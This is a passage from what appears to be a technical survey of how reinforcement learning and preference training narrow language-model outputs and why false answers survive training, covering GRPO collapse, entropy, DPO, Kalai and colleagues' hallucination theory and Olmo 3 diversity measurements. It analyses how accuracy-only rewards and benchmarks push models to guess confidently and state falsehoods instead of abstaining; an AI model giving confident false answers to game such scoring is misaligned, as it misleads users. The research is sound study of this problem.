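Both correct answers gain, but the ratio between them rises from 3 to 3.4, and the next step starts from that wider gap. If each answer has its own logit and the steps are very small, the whole path has an exact solution. Let $m$ be the model's accuracy and $h$ the difference between the two correct answers' probabilities, divided by their sum. From this starting point,

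$$\frac{h^3}{(1-h^2)^2} = \frac{m}{3(1-m)}.$$

| Accuracy | Common correct | Rare correct | Ratio | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 10% | 3 | 1.30 |
| 90% | 80% | 10% | 8 | 0.92 |
| 99% | 95% | 4% | 24 | 0.32 |
| 99.9% | 98.6% | 1.3% | 74 | 0.11 |

The probability of the rarer correct answer rises to about 12.5% while the wrong answer still has plenty of probability to lose, then falls, even though the rarer answer earned full reward every time it was sampled. The KL-penalized optimum with the same 99% accuracy would give the two correct answers probabilities of 74% and 25%. With large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how fast the probabilities move along this path but not the path itself.

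### Whether expected reward is the cause

The rule behind the example is a theorem in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. For any two outcomes $i$ and $j$ with advantages $A_i$ and $A_j$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i A_i - p_j A_j.$$

The proof covers plain gradient ascent with one logit per outcome and no KL term. The paper concludes from the theorem that maximizing expected reward makes collapse onto a few outcomes inevitable, whatever the optimization algorithm. It supports this broader claim only with a verbal argument, in which the top outcome's lead grows exponentially. In the example above, the lead grows much more slowly, because the average score approaches 1 as wrong answers disappear, and the advantage of a correct answer approaches zero. The ratio still grows without limit, but late in training it grows only as the square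 root of the number of steps.

Whether the model collapses onto a single correct answer depends on the training algorithm. Natural policy gradient, a method that corrects for how the network represents probabilities, changes each logit in proportion to the advantage alone. The logits of the two correct answers then get the same push of 0.6, so their probabilities stay in a 3:1 ratio and approach 75% and 25%. Since the objective is the same but the collapse doesn't happen, the pressure towards a single correct answer comes from ordinary gradient ascent. Language-model developers rarely use the natural gradient because it takes too much computation.

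A KL penalty also changes the outcome, because it pulls the model back toward the original 3:1 ratio, and GRPO without a penalty has no such pull. With any $\beta$ above zero, the only resting point in the example has that ratio, so a long enough run would eventually undo the drift. When $\beta$ is tiny, the pull is weak, and a run may well stop before it has had much effect.

These calculations treat answers as separate. In a real network, answers share parameters, so an update that raises the probability of one answer can raise or lower the probabilities of thousands of others. The calculations therefore support the direction of the effect better than its size.

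The same paper proposes a remedy, inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the probability of the answer that earned it. In the example, the average pushes become +0.4 for the common correct answer, +0.8 for the rare one and −1.2 for the wrong one, so the rare answer gains on the common one until each has a probability of 50%. The paper proves that under idealized training the probabilities end up proportional to the rewards. The practical version estimates an answer's probability from how often it appears in the group, so it divides the reward by 0.25 for an answer that appears twice in a group of eight.

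The main test on a language model used Gemma-3 4B, a small model from Google, and puzzles with a complete list of valid solutions. The trained model found 44% of the valid solutions for causal graphs, compared with 16% under ordinary GRPO, 90% for block structures, compared with 32%, and 61% for logical expressions, compared with 10%. This is good evidence that the method preserves variety, but weaker evidence about the cause of collapse, since any method that gives a larger reward to rare valid answers should increase coverage. The estimate also needs enough samples, as the causal-graph figure was only 18% with groups of four.

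Probabilities proportional to reward are a poor target for factual questions when raters are imperfect. If a falsehood scores 0.8 and the truth scores 1, the falsehood stays four-fifths as likely as the truth however long training lasts. The target also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale, and rewards fitted with the Bradley-Terry model have no meaningful zero. Adding ten points to every score would make nonsense nearly as likely as the truth. The method therefore suits checkers that give a score of zero only to failed answers.

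*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) also changes the reward, but sets a quality threshold first. During training, Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, answers each prompt in six numbered roles. A response that passes the threshold earns a bonus based on how much its meaning differs from that of the most similar other response. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training. A reward model sets the threshold, so a false response that it rates highly could pass and earn the bonus. For a question with one right answer, users can leave out the role and get the model's ordinary behavior.

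### Entropy and advantage

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, approach narrowing through entropy. They show that for a small policy-gradient step of size $\eta$, again with separate logits, the change in entropy is approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ln \pi(a),\ \pi(a)A(a)\big).$$

Entropy falls when likely answers score above average, because training then strengthens what the model already tends to produce. It rises when rare answers score above average or likely answers fail. In the worked example, the first step raises entropy from 1.30 to 1.38 bits because the most likely answer is wrong. Entropy falls later, once the correct answer is the most likely one. The advantage depends on whether the checker accepts an answer, so a common misconception that it accepts lowers entropy just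 as a common correct answer does.

When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, the measured fall in entropy and the covariance followed similar curves. The covariance stayed positive throughout and was larger on easier prompts, where the model's likely answers were more often right.

They also report a fitted relation between entropy and performance. They trained 11 base models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming with the KL coefficient set to zero. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. The test score $R$ closely followed

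$$R = -a e^{H} + b,$$

with $a$ and $b$ fitted separately for each model and type of task. At zero entropy the formula gives a ceiling of $b - a$. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the score 200 steps later with an average error of 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming.

The formula is useful for forecasting, but it doesn't show that a model has to give up entropy to gain accuracy. Entropy and accuracy both change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve would relate them even if neither caused the other. Cui and colleagues caution that different patterns appeared in work with other models or with training answers from another source. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites experiments in which performance still improved when researchers deliberately minimized entropy, and raises the question of whether the two have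 a direct causal link.

Interventions give better evidence. Cui and colleagues first rewarded entropy directly. A coefficient of 0.001 made little difference, 0.01 made entropy explode, and 0.005 held it steady but did not outperform the other runs. A KL penalty also kept entropy stable but lowered the score. Keeping the distribution broad was therefore not enough to improve results.

They then targeted the tokens with the largest covariance. At the first training step, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 over all tokens. One method, Clip-Cov, randomly selects 2 in every 10,000 tokens from those with high covariance and leaves them out of the update. The other, KL-Cov, penalizes changes to the highest-ranked tokens. Averaged over seven mathematics tests, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 45.8 with plain GRPO, 50.3 with Clip-Cov and 52.2 with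 KL-Cov. The 7-billion-parameter model gained about two points. Entropy in these runs stayed well above the plain GRPO level, so the fitted curve describes training without intervention, and its ceiling isn't a fixed limit of the model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of many training runs, reports that Clip-Cov slows collapse but doesn't always prevent it. In one run, an early improvement was followed by a collapse in response length.

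A routine safety limit in the algorithm also affects entropy. GRPO often reuses a batch of samples for several updates, and it stops adjusting a token once its probability has moved by more than a set fraction, commonly 20%. A good token at 1% can therefore rise only to about 1.2%, whereas a good token at 90% is unrestricted because its limit would be 108%. The upper limit thus mostly restricts rare tokens. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that the upper limit lowers entropy, while the lower limit, which restrains cuts to badly scored tokens, raises it. When Cui and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28%, the larger model's average score rose to 47.2, but training later became unstable.

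Most of this work measures entropy token by token, which can differ from variety in the final answers. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, drew 32 responses per question from several models before and after RLVR. For ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. A developer who watches only token entropy could miss this narrowing of answers. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that models with more severe entropy collapse also tend to have worse-calibrated confidence.

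### Answers that training never samples

An answer can be rewarded only after the model has produced it. Suppose the correct answer to a question has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and GRPO samples a group of eight answers each time the question comes up in training. The correct answer will appear in about one of every 1,250 groups. In nearly all the others, every sample fails, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

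When the base model gets a fact wrong with near certainty, a checker may reject every sampled answer without weakening the misconception, because no sampled answer scores higher than the others. A reward model, by contrast, usually gives slightly different scores to different wordings of the same falsehood, so RLHF would still shift the model towards whichever wording raters like best. Rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" also has no direct effect if it never gives that answer during training.

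The argument is about which answers a model can produce in practice. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model normally gives every finite response some positive probability, so a missing answer is extremely rare rather than impossible. Even after 8,192 failures in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 1 in 2,700.

They also prove that with a reward of 0 or 1, the KL-penalized optimum never lowers the probability of a correct answer, so ideal training can't make a solvable question harder to solve. With $\beta = 0.2$, the probability of the 1-in-10,000 answer would rise to about 1.5%, and repeated sampling would easily find it. Yet across the comparisons that Wu and colleagues ran, trained models lost the ability to solve more questions than they became able to solve. Chance can explain individual losses, but a systematic loss must come from something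 the ideal calculation leaves out, such as limited sampling or the side effects of training on other questions.

Wu and colleagues say that their comparisons of complete training recipes can't identify which component is responsible. But when they compared SFT with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using the same base model and dataset, SFT preserved access better. That fits the sampling explanation, because SFT supplies answers the model would otherwise have to find itself. The result isn't conclusive, because the two methods also update the network differently. Shared parameters can help as well as harm, since practice on easier questions may raise the probability of a correct answer to a harder one before the model has ever sampled it.

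### Training on fixed pairs

Basic DPO doesn't sample from the model during training, so the probability-times-advantage rule doesn't apply. Its loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and the rejected response, measured relative to the reference model. Suppose the preferred response falls from 30% to 20% while the rejected one falls from 10% to 1%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss improves from 0.69 to 0.60, even though the preferred response has become less likely. The remaining responses, which nobody compared, have together gained 19 percentage points.

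If each response had its own logit, the preferred response's probability could not fall in this way. In a network, the two responses share parameters, so lowering the probability of one can also lower the probability of a similar one. "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney," for example, differ only in their last word. The probabilities of the shared opening words cancel out of the loss, so the loss does not penalize making the whole phrasing less likely.

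Some probability moves to unintended responses even when each response has its own logit. In the earlier example, the base model gave 30% to the common correct answer, 10% to the rare correct answer, 40% to the falsehood and 20% to nonsense. Suppose a rater prefers the rare correct answer to the falsehood. Raising the rare answer's logit by 1 and lowering the falsehood's by 1 moves them to 30% and 16%. The common correct answer rises to 33%, but nonsense also rises, to 22%. The comparison contains no information about nonsense, which rises only because the falsehood lost more probability than the rare answer gained. Nonsense would fall below its original 20% only if each logit moved by more than about 1.4, because the rare answer would then gain more probability than the falsehood lost.

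DPO also has no natural stopping point on a small dataset. If a pair appears only once, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities widens, whatever the value of $\beta$. Training therefore treats a single judgement as if all raters would agree, and pushes the probability of the rejected response towards zero even if 40% of raters would have chosen it.

Developers can add the SFT objective for the preferred response, which discourages its probability from falling but doesn't control which other responses become more likely. If developers sampled new responses from the model and had raters compare them, the raters would reject any nonsense that had become more likely, but they would reject falsehoods only if they could recognize them.

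## Statistical theory of why false answers survive training

Feedback changes the probabilities of answers that a model can already give, so an explanation of why false answers persist has to start with pretraining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining produces plausible falsehoods even when the training text contains no errors, and that later training leaves many of them in place because common scoring rules reward guessing. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026 as "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations".

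### Errors from error-free text

The proof links writing statements to judging them. Take all the plausible statements on some subject and divide them into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. A judge sees one statement at a time. Half the time it is a valid statement drawn from the training distribution, and half the time it is an error picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge if it accepts statements to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$ and rejects the rest. Kalai and colleagues prove that

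$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is how often the same model misjudges a statement. The term $\delta$ compares the accepted share of the model's output with the accepted share of the training distribution.

If the judge accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above $1/|E|$, so it also generates it. The judge can also reject valid statements. Suppose the rejected ones make up 20% of the training distribution. If $\delta$ is zero, statements that the judge would reject must also make up 20% of the model's output. Each of these statements has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so when errors far outnumber valid statements, very little of this 20% can be valid and nearly all of it is false.

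Kalai and colleagues treat $\delta$ as a measure of miscalibration, though a weaker one than the calibration error described earlier, because it checks the model's probabilities at only one threshold. Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to statements above that threshold, multiplying those probabilities by a constant and renormalizing would reduce the training loss, and a flexible network can easily learn this correction.

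The bound predicts few errors where a model can separate valid statements from invalid ones, as with spelling, and many where the model is poorly suited to the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in all ten trials. The model processes the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spells the word first and correctly counts one D.

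### Facts that appear once

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, nothing in it favors one date over another. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how often such gaps will come up. It uses the share of a sample that consists of items seen exactly once to estimate the probability that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people who appear only once, about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern people the text never mentioned.

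For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; s - \frac{2}{|E|_{\min}} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

The singleton rate $s$ is the share of the $N$ training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, and $|E|_{\min}$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With $s = 20\%$ and $\delta = 0$, the lower bound on the error rate is 18.9% for a billion examples but only 7.7% for a million, because the correction for chance is much larger. The bound can't be much higher, since Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to $s$.

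Comparing three models makes the role of $\delta$ clear. Suppose each has memorized every birthday in its training text, the text always gives a date, and 20% of questions are about people the text doesn't mention.

| Response for people outside the text | $\delta$ | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses spread evenly over 365 dates | 0% | 19.9% |
| Always "1 January" | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Always "I don't know" | 20% | 0% |

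A model must be miscalibrated to avoid these errors, but a miscalibrated model can still make them. Always guessing 1 January reduces calibration as much as abstaining does, without removing any falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, describe post-training as reducing hallucination while making calibration worse. The third model fits that description, but feedback could just as well produce a model like the second.

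Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan that also connects narrowing with accuracy. It shows that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

Kalai and Vempala had already derived a bound based on facts seen once, but in a simpler setting where the model generated documents without a prompt, each document contained at most one fact, and abstention was not considered. The 2025 theory adds prompts and "I don't know" answers, and the older bound follows as a special case of its link between writing answers and judging them.

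The older paper also limits what the singleton bound can explain. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a pretrained model to hallucinate facts that appear several times in its training text. They expect article titles to be among these facts, since authors list their work on web pages and several indexes repeat it. Invented references would then need another cause, such as a network with too little capacity to store every title. The singleton bound may therefore not explain one of the best-known examples in the 2025 paper, in which three chatbots gave wrong titles for Kalai's dissertation.

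Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models small enough to control completely. These models predict each item in a list from the one before it, using lists of film facts such as actor, title and director. As the share of facts seen exactly once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. A hallucination rate below the share of facts seen once is consistent with the theory only if the models are miscalibrated, and miscalibration did increase with that share.

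Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned transformer models and repeated some of the training examples. Repeating as little as 5% of them cut hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. Repetition made the models overconfident in a small set of true facts, which left less probability for invented ones. So concentrating a distribution can reduce falsehood if the probability goes to facts the model has learned well. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper, so it isn't an entirely independent check on their theory.

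### When guessing pays

A pretrained model could still learn to abstain. Whether training encourages this depends on how the reward scores right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and the other two earn 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns $p$ points on average, so guessing has a higher average score than "I don't know" whenever $p$ is above zero. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while abstaining has none.

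Now suppose that each wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering beats abstaining when

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points (the preprint's text misprints it as 2). An answer with a 60% chance of being right then earns $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points on average, so abstaining is better. At 80% confidence the average is $+0.2$, and answering is better.

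The same calculation works for any reward. Answering pays when

$$p > \frac{r_{\text{abstain}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}{r_{\text{right}} - r_{\text{wrong}}},$$

as long as right answers earn more than wrong ones. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to a right answer, 0.8 to a plausible falsehood and 0.5 to "I don't know". The threshold is then $-1.5$, so even an answer that is certainly false earns more than an abstention.

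A checker that gives 0 to both falsehoods and abstentions provides no reason to prefer either on a single question. But a network also learns general tendencies across questions. Suppose it abstains on half of a large group of questions and is right in 30% of the answers it does give. The average reward is 0.15, so answering has an advantage of $+0.15$ and abstaining has an advantage of $-0.15$. Policy-gradient training would make abstention rarer, although 70% of the answers are wrong. With the 3-point penalty, answering would earn $-1.8$ on average, and training would make abstention more common.

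Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to rank models mostly use the zero threshold. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they surveyed gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real users' requests on a scale. Even there, an abstention may score lower under the rubric than a fair response that contains a hallucination.

The effect on rankings can be large. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

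| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks slightly higher, though it gives nearly three times as many false answers. Any threshold above about 4% reverses this ranking. With a penalty of 1 point per error ($t = 0.5$), gpt-5-thinking-mini scores $-4$ points per hundred questions and o4-mini scores $-51$. A model that always abstained would score zero and beat both. The comparison illustrates how scoring affects rankings, but it can't show why the two models behave differently, because they differ in more than their treatment of abstention.

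Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric, in which each question states the penalty and the confidence threshold. They want existing benchmarks to adopt it, because a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence alongside many accuracy rankings. When the penalty is hidden, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be, and no single level of caution suits every grader. An open rubric lets the same model do well at every threshold. For example, a model that is 60% confident of a birthday should give the date at a threshold of $t = 0.5$ and abstain at $t = 0.75$.

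Evaluators could check this behavior by repeating questions at several thresholds and comparing the error rates. They wouldn't have to ask the model to state its confidence as a number or add up the probabilities of every possible wording. Some exams have long penalized wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Developers can add the same penalties to the training reward, as some experiments have done.

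### Teaching a model to answer or hedge

Supervised fine-tuning can encourage a language model to make up answers even before any reward is used. In the talk *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI co-founder Schulman (2023) argues that imitation alone isn't enough to prevent hallucination. The news site The Decoder describes his reasoning with a fine-tuning example that asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the correct answer, *Solo*. If pretraining covered the film, the example teaches the model to report information it has. Otherwise, it teaches the model to produce a film title without having learned which one is right, even though the example itself is accurate.

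The people who write the examples usually can't tell which case applies, because they don't know what the network has learned. Schulman expects the problem to be worse when developers train a small model on the answers of a larger one, which has learned many facts that the small model hasn't. Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) that partly supports him. Fine-tuning on new information reduced hallucination at first, but hallucination later rose.

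Examples can also teach a model to express uncertainty or question a false premise, but Schulman argues that imitation doesn't teach it when to do so. Reinforcement learning could, because it scores the model's own answers. Two models with different knowledge would imitate the same example, but a reward that penalized errors would encourage each to hedge on the questions it tends to get wrong. This requires the network to have some internal signal of whether its answer is likely to be right. Schulman thinks such a signal exists, at least for simple questions.

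Schulman's argument about RLHF is more cautious than his argument about reinforcement learning in general. Raters may lack the information to check a claim, and a reward model fitted to their rankings measures poorly how much better one answer is than another. Schulman says that RLHF rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right". If 90% of raters prefer a right answer to an abstention and 90% prefer an abstention to a wrong answer, the Bradley-Terry model puts both reward gaps at $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, so the threshold for guessing is 50% confidence. If raters can't recognize the error and 80% of them prefer any confident answer to an abstention, right and wrong answers both score about 1.4 points more than "I don't know", so guessing earns more reward than abstaining at any level of confidence.

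Even well-informed raters may set the wrong threshold, because a Bradley-Terry gap reflects how consistently people prefer one response, not how much harm a mistake would do. The same 90% agreement would produce a 50% threshold for both a question about films and one about drug doses.

### Whether benchmarks shape training

Benchmark scores need not be training rewards, since a developer can report accuracy on a public test and still penalize false answers during training. OpenAI accepts part of this objection, writing in its summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The claim is that developers choose data, rewards and finished models with rankings in mind, and so end up favoring models that guess.

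Kalai and colleagues' account of the incentives is reasonable, but they support it with a proof about scoring and a survey of benchmarks, and don't show that changing a benchmark changes how developers train. The code for the journal version, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, describes an experiment on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with four frontier models and different instructions about abstaining. This experiment can test whether instructions alter a finished model's behavior, but not whether benchmarks influenced its training.

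The connection is more direct in RLVR, where an answer checker often applies the same rule as a benchmark, so training can favor guessing even without a leaderboard. In RLHF, the incentive to guess depends on how raters respond to answers that express uncertainty. The 52% abstention rate of gpt-5-thinking-mini also suggests that developers can make a model more cautious while accuracy-based rankings remain in use. Benchmarks are therefore better seen as one pressure on developers than as a complete explanation of why false answers survive training.

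### What abstention costs

OpenAI argues that hallucination is avoidable because a model can abstain when uncertain. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme example of a system that answers only with a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but few people would choose it as an assistant. Someone who asks for a likely diagnosis or a first draft may prefer an uncertain answer to no answer.

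An explicit confidence threshold helps because it can vary with the task. For example, it could be low for a brainstorming tool and high for a medical one. Kalai and colleagues consider penalties based on real harms impractical for general benchmarks, since the harm depends on the question, the application and the user. Whoever chooses a threshold must therefore still judge how harmful errors are compared with missing answers.

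Abstention can also be partial. A model might have too little information to give the exact date of a birthday but enough to place it in autumn, and "sometime in autumn" would then be a useful and honest answer. In other cases, the model could ask for clarification or leave out doubtful details. A scoring rule that has only three categories, right, wrong and "I don't know", gives little guidance on choosing among these options.

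The difficulty grows with the length of the response. Suppose a biography contains 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all are true is $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$. If one falsehood makes the whole response wrong, a threshold of 75% favors refusing to write the biography, although 19 of the 20 claims would be true on average. Scoring each claim separately would avoid this result, but someone would then have to check every claim, and a model could raise its score by adding trivial facts.

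### Search and misapplied knowledge

The singleton bound describes what a model learns from its training text, so it applies less directly to a system that can look things up. Kalai and Vempala suggest consulting a database of facts, even one built only from the training text. If a search finds the right birthday, the system can answer correctly even if the date appeared only once in training.

If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a model whose search finds nothing still has an incentive to invent a date. Search also wouldn't obviously help it count the letters in "DEEPSEEK". OpenAI adds that some questions have no answer that any system can determine. These replies defend the theory's claim about scoring, but they don't establish a minimum hallucination rate for a system with search, or for any post-trained model whose $\delta$ may be large.

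Some errors occur even though the model has the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong et al., July 2026) tests whether common associations override the details of a question. Each of the 2,925 questions in one set describes a scientist in terms that fit two candidates, then adds a fact that rules one out. For example, a question might describe a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and offer Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as answers. A model that associates relativity with Einstein strongly enough may choose him anyway.

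Eight configurations of models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek had error rates from 2.5% to 37.2% in the version that relied most on recalling facts from the candidates' names. In many cases the model picked the wrong scientist even though it correctly answered separate questions about the individual facts. A second set had 500 questions about everyday choices, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Gemini got 18 wrong, GPT 44, Claude 81 and DeepSeek 182.

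Hu and colleagues explain the errors with a theorem in which the more frequent association determines the answer. The theorem assumes that the rest of the question doesn't change the relative weight of the two candidates, which is close to assuming the failure it is meant to explain. The test results are stronger evidence and show that singletons can't account for every hallucination. They don't contradict the broader bound of Kalai and colleagues, which also covers models that handle a task poorly, as in the letter-counting example.

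The threshold rule has a limit, because its penalty discourages a wrong answer only if the model's confidence in that answer is low. Suppose a model has 90% confidence in its answers to questions like the one about Einstein but is right only 40% of the time. With a threshold of 75%, it would keep answering and lose an average of 1.4 points per answer. Training on that penalty could teach the model to be more cautious with such questions, but stating the penalty in the prompt would not correct its confidence.

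## Comparisons of the same model before and after feedback training

Researchers can test theories of narrowing by sampling from the same model before and after each stage of post-training. Post-trained models usually give less varied answers than their base models. The stage that reduces variety most differs between models, and it is often supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rather than feedback training.

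### An early claim and its correction

In the 2022 forum post *Mysteries of mode collapse*, the pseudonymous writer janus reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97 when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. Janus suspected RLHF, but OpenAI later disclosed that it had not used RLHF on this model. It had used human ratings only to select high-scoring samples, which it then fine-tuned the model to imitate.

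*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up from the AI safety company Conjecture, compares text-davinci-002 with its base model and with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The RLHF model did not favor 97 when asked for a random number. Across four prompts asking for random numbers, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy.

One commenter was unconvinced, because text-davinci-003 kept writing sentimental poems whatever the request, while text-davinci-002 easily changed topic and form. The commenter suspected that next-token entropy was the wrong measure. A model can have many options for each word and still end every story the same way, such as with a wedding. Conjecture also noted that OpenAI's report on GPT-4, published soon afterwards, showed lower entropy after RLHF. The exchange corrected the original explanation, but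 a few prompts about random numbers couldn't show that RLHF preserves variety in general.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) made a more controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. In summarization, RLHF produced less diverse responses than SFT, both to a single prompt and across different prompts. But Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that the same study found no meaningful difference for instruction following.

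Other researchers have attributed the loss of diversity to different stages. O'Mahony and colleagues measured diversity at each step of a typical pipeline in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* and, according to Karouzos and colleagues, attributed the loss in creative tasks to the reward step. In story writing, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) found the steepest drop at the DPO stage. In reasoning tasks, *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* reports that pass@k falls during SFT and doesn't recover with reinforcement learning. These findings needn't conflict, since the models, training data and tasks all differed.

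### Olmo 3 stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, using 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They drew 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, including mathematics, programming, summarization, story writing and questions on contested opinions. Their main measure was the average embedding distance between responses to the same prompt. They removed any written reasoning before measuring this distance, so the results apply only to the final answers.

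They tested the base model, Think models (which write out their reasoning before answering), Instruct models (which answer directly), and six RL-Zero models (which had no SFT or DPO). The table gives each stage's change in diversity as a percentage of the base model's level, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
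| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the large early loss in Think to its training data. Think's 2.3 million SFT examples came from only two language models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources.

The Instruct figure for SFT covers two rounds, because Instruct training started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint. The first round reduced diversity to 38% of the base model's level, and the second raised it to 62%, which shows that SFT can also make a model's answers more varied.

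DPO removed much more diversity from Instruct than from Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to Think having little diversity left before DPO. They argue that DPO changes a model only slightly when the preferred and rejected answers are both close to what the model already produces. That is probably part of the explanation, but Instruct also lost a larger share of its remaining diversity, 37% compared with about 11% for Think. Differences between the two sets of preference pairs may have contributed.

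The averages hide large differences between tasks. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the Instruct models lost 39% of the base model's diversity in SFT, regained 21% in DPO, and lost another 37% in reinforcement learning. DPO had a very different effect on summarization, so conclusions about it depend on which task a study tests.

Sampling temperature can't explain the overall loss of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. The lower temperature reduced the base model's diversity by about 11%, so its lead over the trained models would have been somewhat larger at the recommended setting.

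*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), an independent test on an earlier model, OLMo 2, also found narrowing. The researchers announced their predictions in advance, then drew ten responses to each of 300 prompts at four stages of training. Their measure of diversity is based on how surprising each further response is, given the earlier ones. Diversity fell at every step, from the base model through SFT and DPO to RLVR. The drop at RLVR differs from the small increase in the Olmo 3 Think models, so the effect of reinforcement learning seems to depend on the model it is applied to.

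### Similar answers in different words

The Olmo 3 results support the commenter's suspicion about measuring variety word by word. In story writing, the final Think model told more similar stories than the base model, but in more varied language. The average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of varied word use rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Across all tasks, the effective number of different responses among 16 fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

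The stories also improved, at least according to an AI judge, which preferred those of the final Think and Instruct models to the base model's in 97% of comparisons. Someone who reads one story benefits from the training, and the loss of variety is visible only across many stories, whether one person or many people request them.

Embedding distance can also miss disagreements about facts, so Karouzos and colleagues used a second model to judge whether statements in different responses support or contradict each other. A score of 0 means the responses support each other, a score near 1 means they are mostly unrelated, and a higher score means contradictions outweigh agreement. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the final Think model's embedding distance was 79% lower than the base model's, but its contradiction score hardly changed (0.99 compared with 0.97).

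The same happened with contested opinions, where embedding distance fell by 78% but the Think model's contradiction score remained at 1.04. The model may have kept a range of views or may be inconsistent, and Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell which. The scoring is also crude, because it only compares sentences that are in the same position in each response. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that responses with similar embeddings make the same claims. This matters for factual accuracy because when two answers contradict each other, at least one is false.

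Researchers usually judge methods for preventing narrower outputs by wording or embedding distance, but *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that the openings and emotional arcs of stories still became uniform when models were trained with these methods.

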